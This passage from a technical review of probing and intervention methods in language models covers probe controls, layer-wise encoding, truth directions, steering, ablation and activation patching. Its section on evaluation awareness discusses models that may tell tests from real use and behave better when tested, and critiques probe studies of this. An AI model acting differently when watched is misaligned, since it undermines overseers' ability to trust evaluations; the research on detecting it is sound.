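| Gemma-3-4B | 94.2 / 24.0 | 99.7 / 38.4 | 99.6 / 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9 / 23.3 | 99.6 / 31.7 | 99.5 / 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1 / 32.5 | 99.9 / 46.0 | 99.6 / 43.4 |

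A probe on the first layer could already reach most of the accuracy achieved on familiar data. On AdvBench, probes on later layers did 8 to 18 points better, a difference that barely shows in the familiar-data results. But they still did badly on AdvBench, and one reason may be that the residual stream carries surface cues to later layers. A peak in accuracy in the middle of the model therefore doesn't prove that a probe reads meaning.

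An early peak in accuracy is especially suspect if the property should depend on how words combine. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's probes for cognitive demand reached 90% accuracy by layer 2 in Qwen3-4B. Verbs such as "list" and "design" tend to go with particular levels of Bloom's taxonomy, so vocabulary is a plausible explanation. An early peak is expected for a property that does depend on vocabulary, such as the language of a text.

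A text-only baseline is the same for every layer, so researchers can draw it as a horizontal line on the depth profile. They have to run the other checks separately at each layer. In Voita and Titov's results, accuracy on random tags fell from 96.3% at layer 0 to 89.4% at layer 2, so researchers can't infer the selectivity at one layer from the selectivity at another.

Probes with random, untrained weights are another control. In the first version of Carmichael's study, Gemma 3 1B scored 0.388, the highest of any model outside the Pythia suite, but an untrained probe on the same activations scored 0.213. Carmichael attributed the high score to the geometry of the activations. The revised version gives 0.216 for this model at layer 11, where an untrained probe scored −0.004. Flat profiles can also produce meaningless early peaks. Llama 3.2 3B scored highest at layer 0, but no layer scored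 above 0.12.

### How far a linear probe's simplicity helps

A linear probe can memorize much of a task, although people often argue that it has too few parameters to learn one by itself. Having fewer parameters does limit memorization to some extent. In Hewitt and Liang's study, linear probes were much more selective than neural networks at similar accuracy, but they still reached 71.2% accuracy on random tags. With 45 tags and 1,024 dimensions, a linear probe has about 46,000 weights. Restricting the weight matrix to rank 10 lowered accuracy to 64.0% on random tags but only to 97.0% on real tags, so most of that capacity was unnecessary for the real task.

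Restricting a probe to be linear does little to stop it from relying on vocabulary, phrasing or confidence, because a single direction can encode any of them. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Gemma-3-4B, a support vector machine, logistic regression and a small neural network all scored only about 23% to 30% on the altered prompts. Even the difference of means, which has no tuned parameters, includes every cue that differs on average between the two classes.

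Restricting a probe to be linear can make it miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for grammatical links between words, a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, was 89.0% accurate and a neural network was 92.3% accurate. The network also scored 93.0% on the control task, so its advantage could reflect nonlinear structure in the activations or its greater capacity to memorize.

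## What early, middle and late layers tend to encode

Before neural networks became standard, engineers built language software as a pipeline of separate programs. One program labelled each word's part of speech and passed the result to a parser, which worked out the grammatical structure. Later programs marked names, identified who did what to whom (semantic roles) and linked pronouns to the people or things they refer to (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that these properties appear in the same order across the layers of BERT, an early transformer from Google, with parts of speech first and coreference last.

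This and similar findings led to the common summary that language models in general encode surface features in early layers, grammar in middle layers and meaning in late layers. But BERT learned to fill in hidden words, so its attention draws on tokens on both sides, while most current models predict the next token and attend only to earlier ones.

The order was also less tidy than the summary suggests. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) compared a Dutch BERT with a multilingual one on four tasks. Both models followed roughly the same order, but the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual one. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, used a probe that accounts for token position, training round and random seed as well as layer. They found stronger regularities than the one across layers and doubt that depth is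 the best way to explain how BERT works.

### Word identity and inflection in modern models

The broadest retest on newer models covers only the bottom of the pipeline, the properties of individual words. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT Base to Llama-3.1 8B, for each word's lexeme and inflection. The *lexeme* is the dictionary word it belongs to, so "walk" and "walked" share a lexeme. The *inflection* is its grammatical form, such as past tense for both "walked" and "jumped". The texts were in six languages, and the probes read the residual stream at the word's last token.

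Linear probes identified inflection at every layer, with about 90% to 100% accuracy in English and 80% to 90% in Turkish, the hardest of the six languages. Selectivity, the margin over a control task with random labels, was 40 to 60 points, so the probes were not simply memorizing words. Accuracy for lexemes in English started at 80% to 100% and fell with depth, most steeply in BERT-style models and least in the large next-token predictors. In Turkish it fell from 95% to 25%.

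Inflection is encoded in the early layers, as in the pipeline picture, but also in all the later ones, because information stays in the residual stream until a layer erases it. An order like the one Tenney and colleagues reported is therefore best understood as a claim about where properties first become readable.

Li and Subramani also describe lexeme information as increasingly non-linear with depth, and a small neural network read it slightly better than a linear probe at most depths. However, the network was less selective than the linear probe, so its extra accuracy may come from memorization. The control task is also poorly suited to lexemes, because a probe that recognizes the form "walked" can learn a random label for it about as easily as it can learn its lexeme. Lexeme selectivity was close to zero at every layer, but this could happen even in a model that stores word identity perfectly.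 The results show that word identity becomes harder to read linearly with depth, but not whether the model re-encodes it or loses it.

Li and Subramani then counted how many principal components it takes to account for half of the variance in the activations. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of most remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

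| Model | Dimensions | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 768 | 123 | 100 | 88 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 113 | 1 | 118 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 391 | 1 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 184 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 216 | 8 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 373 | 240 | 35 |

In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Qwen2.5, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance. This coincides with a few coordinates that take very large values, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B compared with 30 to 40 in Llama. Such coordinates can make a representation look more compressed than it is. Suppose one of Qwen's 1,536 coordinates has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate accounts for 99.8% of the variance, yet the other 1,535 vary as much as they would without it. A probe can give the large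 coordinate a tiny weight and read the rest, which would explain why inflection stayed readable in these layers.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) studied what layers do by removing one layer at a time, or swapping two neighbouring layers, in GPT-2 and Pythia models of 12 to 48 layers. They compared each altered model's next-token predictions with the original's on a million tokens of text.

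The residual stream explains why a model might survive this. Write $F_1$ and $F_2$ for everything that two neighbouring layers add. In the normal order, the stream after both layers is

$$h + F_1(h) + F_2\big(h + F_1(h)\big),$$

and after a swap it is

$$h + F_2(h) + F_1\big(h + F_2(h)\big).$$

Swapping the two layers gives the same result if neither layer's output depends on what the other adds. Deleting the first layer always removes $F_1$'s contribution, leaving $h + F_2(h)$, so swapping should do less damage.

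The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, without retraining, when middle layers were deleted or swapped. Models with more layers were more robust. But deleting or moving the first layer wrecked every model's predictions, and swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

From these results and several further measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages.

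| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine tokens into words and names | Attention focuses on the previous five tokens, and the model fails without its first layer |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the text | Probe accuracy rises, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote specific tokens appear near the midpoint and are most common at about 85% depth |
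| Residual sharpening | Remove outdated features and unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress specific tokens outnumber those that promote them in the last layers |

"Ensembling" means that many neurons each contribute a little to predicting the same token. To test this, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing", using the activations of 32 promoting and suppressing neurons. Probes on groups of neurons beat every probe on a single neuron, and some groups of promoting neurons beat the model's own predictions.

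The deletion and swap experiments support dividing the layers into the first layer, a robust middle, and the last layer or two, but they do not show a boundary within the middle. The evidence for splitting the middle into building features and making predictions comes from neuron counts and the logit lens. The logit lens is unreliable in lower layers, so it may understate how much progress the model makes toward its prediction in the first half. The neuron counts are better evidence because they come from the weights and change with depth in a similar way in 11 models from three families. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that averaging over many tokens may hide different patterns for particular kinds of token.

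The robustness of the middle layers also makes small differences between depth profiles less meaningful. If a model works almost as well with layers 14 and 15 swapped, a probe score that peaks at layer 14 in one model and layer 15 in another is unlikely to reflect a difference in function.

### Why a middle layer often beats the last one

If the last layers specialize in the next token, their activations should be less useful for other purposes. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Layer by Layer* on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark for text embeddings, which covers classification, clustering and ranking texts by similarity. Their models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and the best layer was usually around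 the middle.

Skean and colleagues explain this as a balance between keeping information and discarding noise, which they measure with an entropy. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between token activations, and let $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ be each one's share of the total. The entropy of order $\alpha$ is

$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}.$$

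As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, and $e^{S_1}$ is roughly the number of directions in use. Four equal shares give 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. For $\alpha = 2$ and centred activations, $e^{S_2}$ is the effective number of dimensions, $p_{\text{eff}}$, from the discussion of effect sizes.

In Pythia and Mamba, the entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, while in BERT it changes much less. Skean and colleagues conclude that next-token training creates a bottleneck at mid-depth. They found the same dip in models that predict images piece by piece, which suggests that the training objective matters more than the type of data.

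The finding that middle layers do better is better supported than the bottleneck explanation. BERT's middle layers also beat its last one, although BERT has no sharp dip, so a bottleneck can't be necessary for the advantage. The dip in Pythia may also come partly from a few huge coordinates, which Li and Subramani found in the middle of a larger Pythia model. A simpler explanation for the middle layers' advantage is that the last layers discard or rescale whatever the next prediction doesn't need, as in Lad and colleagues' final stage.

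The size of the gain depends on the measure. Clustering and similarity ranking compare activations directly, so a large irrelevant component can distort the result, while a trained probe can learn to ignore it. This may be why Odonnat and colleagues found much smaller gains from changing the layer alone, although their trained probes also did best at 50% to 70% depth.

### The truth of statements

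Whether a sentence is true depends on how its words fit together, so truth is a harder test of the order in which features appear across layers than inflection is. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models, using statements that take different numbers of steps to check. The probes read the activation at the final full stop. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

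| Type of statement | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle layers |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers |
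| Counting, five or six cities | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany: … | Late layers |
| Arithmetic, one to three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | Late layers |

A model can judge a counting statement about two cities without counting, by checking that both are in France. The truth of these statements became readable at about the same layer as the truth of statements that join two facts, which suggests that the model uses this shortcut. The shortcut doesn't work for longer lists, and their truth became readable only in much later layers. Longer lists involve more text as well as more steps, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the truth of the short arithmetic statements also became readable only in late layers.

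The probe for single facts was nearly perfect from layer 4, but at the early layers it had not found a general truth direction. On negated facts, its AUC was about 0 at layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. From the middle layers on, it worked for both kinds of statement.

An earlier result helps to explain the reversal. Bürger and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could separate true from false statements with about 94% accuracy using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. They needed two directions to do it, one that represents truth in general and one whose meaning flips when the sentence contains "not". Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. In a simplified version, the part of the activation that depends on truth is

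$$\tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $t_G$ is the general direction and $t_P$ the one that flips. On affirmative statements, the difference of means between true and false is $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a probe trained on them follows $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, the difference of means is $2(t_G - t_P)$. If the two directions are at right angles, the gap between true and false scores on negated statements is proportional to

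$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2.$$

When $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the gap is negative and the probe reverses true and false for negated statements. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 and $t_G$ about 0.10. At layer 12 both explained about 0.33, and in later layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. The formula therefore predicts reversed scores at layer 7, chance at layer 12 and correct scores in later layers, which fits the transfer results well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition around layer 12 rather than the whole model.

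They also suggest that the early probes capture surface features, but the product $\tau p$ allows another interpretation. It is $+1$ for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and $-1$ for both sentences about Australia, so it tracks whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". The early layers may already have retrieved the fact, and later layers may then apply the negation. The probes alone can't confirm this, because "Paris" and "France" often occur together and word association could produce the same pattern.

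The probe directions also changed considerably when Poulis and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt to judge whether the statement was correct, and transfer to factual tasks could improve.

### Cognitive demand

A model may represent what kind of question it has received many layers before it can represent the answer. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's probes for the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy reached 90% accuracy between layers 2 and 11, and accuracy stayed high through the final layer. These early-layer results are consistent with the late-layer results for arithmetic, because recognizing that a question asks for a design doesn't require designing anything.

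Most of the probes' errors fall between neighbouring levels, which Raimondi and Gabbrielli take as evidence that the models represent the levels in order. The main exception is that the probes confuse "apply" with "create", which are three levels apart. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect this happens because questions of both types often contain direct instructions, so the probes may well be relying partly on phrasing. They also found that the distances between the levels' mean activations grow quickly from about layer 5 in Llama, but these are raw distances, so the growth may only reflect longer activation vectors.

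### Awareness of being evaluated

Safety researchers want to know whether a model can tell a test from real use, because a model that can tell the difference might behave better when tested. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that probe scores for this distinction rise steadily with model size. The Qwen models, which they left out of the main analysis, did not follow this trend, and their best probes were in unusually late layers.

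In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement with more model sizes per family. Manek computed a difference of means at each layer from 203 pairs of prompts, then used it to score 400 new descriptions of tests and deployments.

| Model | Highest AUC | Relative depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
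| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 |

The AUC does not rise steadily with model size in any of the three families, which is good evidence against a simple scaling law. Manek's main claim is that the best layer moves from late to early as Qwen and Gemma models get larger. One tentative explanation is that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly, which makes it available in earlier layers.

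The evidence for this shift is weak, and the earliest peak is probably an artifact. A relative depth of 0.02 in Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, is layer 1. Manek read the residual stream *before* each layer's attention, so by that description the layer 1 activations are the raw token embeddings. The difference of means came from the answer token at the end of each prompt, such as "A" or "B". At this point, the activation at that token is just the embedding of the letter, which is the same in every prompt. If "A" marks the evaluation answer in a fraction $q$ of the pairs and "B" in the rest, the difference of means is

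$$(2q - 1)(e_A - e_B),$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two embeddings. This direction contains no information about being tested. An AUC of 0.754 along it would mean that the words in the two sets of descriptions happen to have different average projections onto the difference between two letters. In the 32B model, the peak comes after only one layer has run.

The Gemma shift depends on the 27B model, whose highest AUC was only 0.586. With 200 items per class, an uninformative probe's AUC has a standard error of 0.029, and Manek reports the best of 46 layers, so the location of this peak means little. The best layer also varied when Noël resampled the data behind this claim. Llama 3.2 showed no shift, but Manek tested only two sizes, which are close together.

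### A model trained on a known hidden tree

Nobody knows the correct depth profile for natural language. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trains small transformers on an artificial language, which comes closer to a case with a known answer.

Each sentence is generated from a hidden tree. A symbol at the top expands into two or three symbols, each of those expands again, and after three rounds there are 8 to 27 tokens. Each level has eight possible symbols. The model gets every token but the last, which it learns to predict. It never receives the tree, but Parley knows the hidden symbols and can calculate the lowest possible prediction error for someone who knows the rules up to a given level.

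In the simpler version, every expansion has three branches, so all the trees have the same shape. Parley trained a three-layer model on these sentences and probed the final position for the missing token. After layer 1, the probe did as well as possible using one level of rules. It did as well as possible using two levels after layer 2, and three levels after layer 3. Each layer added one level of structure, which makes this a clear example of the pipeline idea.

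The problem is harder when the number of branches varies, because three neighbouring tokens may be one group of three, or the last token of another group followed by a group of two. The best strategy is the *inside–outside algorithm*. Its inside pass works upwards from the tokens, calculating how likely each hidden symbol is to have produced each stretch of text. Its outside pass works back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out groups that are plausible only locally.

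Models with 6 and 12 layers learned this version. Parley probed for the highest-level hidden symbol, which covers the first nine tokens, at the ninth token. The probe's accuracy levelled off by the middle of both models, but predictions of the last token kept improving through the second half. Early in training, when the models used only the last few tokens, the prediction probe stopped improving after the first few layers.

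The test sentences all had three branches everywhere, a shape that makes up about 0.01% of the varied training data. The models are unlikely to have memorized the answers, so the probes' success is good evidence that the models learned the hidden structure.

This case supports several assumptions behind layer-wise probing. Linear probes recovered the hidden variables, and the profiles changed with the computation the task required. Probe accuracy for the highest-level symbol levelled off by about layer 3 in the 6-layer model and layer 6 in the 12-layer model, so relative depth was a better guide than layer number. The case also supports Lad and colleagues' broad division between building features and making predictions.

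Parley has limits as a calibration. It provides the hidden symbols and the best possible predictions, but not which layer should perform each step. The models compared on fixed and varying trees also differ in their number of layers, because three-layer models did not fully learn the harder version. A language with eight symbols per level is also far simpler than English, so the halfway point may not carry over to large models.

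### Which regularities hold across models

The most general pattern is that the last layers specialize in producing the output. This pattern appears in the embedding tasks, the neuron counts and the hidden-tree models, and it covers next-token predictors from several families and, in the embedding tasks, BERT. There is also good evidence that, *within* one model, results that take more steps to compute become readable in later layers. Both patterns describe the order in which things appear across layers, and neither implies that a given property has a fixed layer or relative depth.

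Some of the differences between profiles come from which token is probed. Li and Subramani probe each word at its own token, where the embedding already identifies the word, so their profile can do little except fall. Poulis and colleagues probe the final full stop, whose embedding contains nothing about the statement, so their profile has to start at chance and rise. A word property measured at the full stop could well look like a middle-layer property.

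Other patterns appear only in some model families or with some measures. Dimensionality collapses in the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 but not Llama 3.1, and this collapse barely affects probes for inflection. Training can also change a model's layer-wise profile without changing the architecture. The profiles of the varying-tree models changed between early and late training, and some distilled models gain mainly in their late layers.

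The effect of model size is unresolved. The hidden-tree models spread the same computation over more layers, which would keep relative depth constant. Manek's results suggest large shifts, but they are based on unreliable peaks. A convincing test would need to compare several sizes from one family, read each model at the same site and token position, and include error bars on the location of each peak.

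## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe's direction depends on how activations differ between examples with and without a property. The probe's training contains no information about what the later layers compute from those activations, and the model's behaviour depends on that computation.

Suppose a property $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and layer 10 stores it in two coordinates. The first is $z$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the second is $z$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the later layers use only the second. Fisher's discriminant weights the coordinates 100 to 1, so the probe relies almost entirely on the first and is almost always right. Adding a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction changes the second coordinate by only 0.01, so the output barely changes. Adding a vector of the same length along the difference between the two class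 means changes the second coordinate by 0.71.

A small change $\delta$ to the activation at layer $l$ changes an output score $y$ by about $g_l \cdot \delta$, where $g_l$ is the gradient of $y$ with respect to that activation. A property can be easiest to read at one layer while $g_l \cdot \delta$ is largest at another.

Testing whether the model uses information requires an intervention. A change is *sufficient* for a behaviour if making it produces the behaviour, and information is *necessary* if removing it stops the behaviour.

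### Adding a direction

In steering, the researcher picks a layer and a direction $v$, runs the model up to that layer, and replaces the activation at some or all tokens with

$$h_l' = h_l + \alpha v.$$

The later layers then run as usual, and the researcher compares the output with that of an unmodified run. If the behaviour becomes more common at positive $\alpha$ and less common at negative $\alpha$, adding the direction is sufficient to shift the behaviour on those prompts. This does not show that the model normally relies on the direction, because the added vector may push activations to values that ordinary text never produces.

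Bajwa and Poesio (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026) scaled $\alpha$ to the gap between the class means and tested coefficients from −2 to 2. Sadeghi and Becker scaled it to the activation's length, using $h + a\lVert h \rVert w$ with a unit vector $w$. They also measured each direction's side effect on neutral sentences, using the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering. Comparing directions at an equal side effect prevents one from appearing more effective only because it disturbs the model more.

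The same study shows why random directions are an important control. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of "I don't know" answers rose by 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers had been inconsistent. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7 points, so most of the effect was specific to the "unknown" direction. Steering also corrected 11% of errors on questions the model sometimes answered correctly. This is weak evidence that steering retrieves hidden facts, because the random direction corrected 6%, and in Gemma it corrected more (9%) than the "unknown" direction did (3%). These groups contained only 71 and 35 questions.

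A failed steering attempt is weak evidence that the model ignores a property, because the direction may be wrong. For truthfulness, the best direction from Sadeghi and Becker's family of probes changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better for steering. The reverse was true for sycophancy. The difference of means is a sensible first choice for steering, but it isn't always the best.

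### Removing or replacing a component

Ablation removes the activation's component along a unit direction $w$:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

Removing the component of the activations along $w$ makes a linear probe along $w$ give every example the same score. If the behaviour being tested disappears and the text stays coherent, the component was necessary for that behaviour.

Setting the component to zero is not always neutral. In the two-dimensional example from the introduction to probes, $w$ was $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the average components along it were 6.4 for true statements and 1.4 for false ones. For $h = (3, 5)$ the component is 5.8, and removing it gives $(-0.48, 0.36)$. The new component is 0, which is further from the true statements than the average false statement is. The intervention has therefore pushed the activation towards "false" instead of removing the distinction. Replacing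 the component with a reference value $c$ avoids this:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w + c\,w.$$

With $c = 3.9$, the midpoint between the classes, the result is $(1.86, 3.48)$ and the probe's score is zero.

Removing a single direction is often not enough, because other directions may carry the same information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe beat guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point, then measured how well BERT could still predict the word at each position. The table gives results for the last layer, with the word visible in the input. Without any removal, BERT was 94% accurate.

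| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe for phrase starts was 26 points better than guessing the most common label, yet removing everything it could use did not hurt word prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is too few to rule out a relationship. Removing 738 random directions hurt word prediction nearly as much as removing grammatical relations, so the large drop in the first row is weak evidence that the model uses grammar. The part-of-speech result is much more convincing evidence that the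 model uses the property removed.

Removing a property also removes whatever correlates with it. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information. Their method also leaves nonlinear information in place. If removal doesn't change the model's predictions, the model may still be using a nonlinear form of the property, or it may have used the property before that layer.

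### Copying activations between runs

Activation copying, usually called activation patching, replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. The researcher runs a source input that produces the behaviour and a target input that doesn't, saves the source activation at layer $l$, and runs the target again with

$$h_l^{\text{target}} \leftarrow h_l^{\text{source}}.$$

If $y$ measures the behaviour, the share that the copy restores is

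$$E_l = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{target}}}{y_{\text{source}} - y_{\text{target}}}.$$

A value near 1 means this activation is sufficient to carry the difference between the inputs. Copying in the opposite direction, from an input without the behaviour into one with it, tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour. The copied values are realistic because they come from a real input, but their combination with the rest of the target run may not be.

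Copying a whole activation transfers everything that differs between the two inputs, so it tests a location rather than a property. To test the property, one can copy only the component along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h^{\text{target}} + \big(w \cdot h^{\text{source}} - w \cdot h^{\text{target}}\big)\,w.$$

A useful control is a source input that differs in topic and wording but has the same value of the property as the target. Copying from it should have little effect.

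Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, copied activations to find where OLMo-2 models represent instructions, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." They saved the residual stream at the instruction's last token, then gave the model only the query, preceded by a filler token, and copied the saved activation onto the filler. In some layers this raised the rank of the correct answer, so the activation carried usable information about the task before the model had processed the query. A linear probe identified the task from these activations with over 98% accuracy.

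Copying at two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In a task about whether an animal can fly, copying at layers 3 and 7 of a 1-billion-parameter model worked well, but copying at either layer alone worked much less well. A sweep that tests one layer at a time would underestimate the importance of both layers.

The residual stream may explain this result. A copy at layer 7 comes too late for query tokens that draw on the instruction in earlier layers. A copy at layer 3 reaches those tokens, but the model must then compute the filler's later activations without the rest of the instruction. Copying at both layers reaches the query tokens early and also supplies the filler's later activations.

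Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction vectors are linearly separable but act nonlinearly. Their statistical test probably overstates the evidence, because they chose the ten pairs of copies with the largest average effect for each task before testing whether the effects were more than additive. Their main measure, one divided by the answer's rank, can also make effects look more than additive. Suppose each copy alone moves the answer from rank 1,000 to rank 100, and both together move it to rank 10. The score is then 0.01 for each copy and 0.1 for the pair, even though the second copy improves the rank tenfold, just as the first did. The answer's logit does not have this problem, and it showed a similar pattern.

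They also traced the attention heads on the paths from the instruction to the answer. Heads in the first few layers were active in similar ways across tasks, while the activity of later heads differed between tasks. They interpret the instruction vector as selecting which later heads process the query. The tracing involved no intervention, so this interpretation needs a further test, such as disabling the heads that one task uses and checking whether the model can still perform other tasks.

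### How depth affects an intervention

Let $\delta_l$ be the change to a token's activation after layer $l$, and let $F_{l+1}$ be everything the next layer adds. If nothing changes at other tokens, then

$$\delta_{l+1} = \delta_l + F_{l+1}(h_l + \delta_l) - F_{l+1}(h_l).$$

Suppose an intervention adds $\delta_l$ to the residual stream at layer $l$. If the next layer's output doesn't depend on the change, $\delta_l$ passes through intact. The layer may also add a vector close to $-\delta_l$, which nearly cancels the change, or one in the same direction as $\delta_l$, which amplifies it. An early intervention goes through many such steps, so its final effect is hard to predict from its size.

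Evidence suggests that later layers can recover information removed from an early one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. When they removed it from an upper layer, the probes lost 17 to 46 points. The early layers may still have mattered, but later layers could rebuild the information from other tokens or from nonlinear traces that the removal left behind.

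*Stories in Space* (2026) found that added vectors can fade too. Steering at a layer where probes were close to their best did not change behaviour, and probes on later layers showed that the effect disappeared within a few layers. The effect of steering across a range of layers lasted to the output. The paper attributes the fading to self-repair by the model. The vector may instead have stayed in the residual stream while later probes read a different direction. Measuring $\delta$ itself at each layer could test this.

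The later an intervention is made, the less computation it can influence. A change at layer 25 cannot affect the information that attention moved between tokens in layers 1 to 24. A change after the last layer passes through only the final normalization and the output matrix before it affects the next-token scores. This can be enough to promote a particular word, but not to change the reasoning in earlier layers.

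If a researcher copies the full activation at the last token after the last layer from one run into another, the next-token prediction is identical to the source run's, so $E_l$ is exactly 1 for any property. A rise towards 1 in the final layers is therefore guaranteed and doesn't show where the model computed the property.

A direction may also change its meaning between layers. For example, the early truth direction that Poulis and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B reverses on negated statements, so adding it at a late layer would test a mixture of truth and sentence form. Bajwa and Poesio avoid this by computing a separate direction for every layer they steer. Using one direction at all layers can still test whether its meaning stays the same, but a weak effect may then be due to the direction rather than the layer.

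### Comparing the best layers for reading and steering

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe scores best. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), for example, uses layer 48 of Llama-3.3-70B because its probe scores best there. Several recent studies measured both probe accuracy and steering effect at each layer and found that the best layer for probing can differ considerably from the best layer for steering.

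Sadeghi and Becker did this at ten depths. The table shows two of their six combinations of model and property, both in models with 32 layers, numbered from zero. The steering effect for truthfulness is the change in the log-likelihood gap between the correct answer and the best wrong one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive versus negative words. In both cases, the added vector is a tenth as long as the activation.

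| Layer | Truthfulness in Llama: AUC | Steering effect | Sentiment in Qwen3.5-9B: AUC | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.880 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.943 | 0.364 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.964 | 0.589 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 0.967 | 1.050 |
| 24 | 0.939 | 0.041 | 0.957 | 1.266 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.955 | 1.359 |

From layer 10 onwards, the AUC hardly changes in either model, but the steering effect falls almost to zero for truthfulness and almost quadruples for sentiment. One plausible reason is that steering sentiment only requires promoting positive words, which a late layer can do directly, while preferring a true answer depends on earlier processing of the question.

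However, the AUC comes from the best direction at each layer and the steering effect from the difference-of-means direction, so part of the mismatch between the two curves may come from the choice of direction rather than depth.

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared the layers for emotion in three models that process text, sound and images. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) made the same comparison for speakers' attributes in speech models. Layer numbers below follow each study's own convention.

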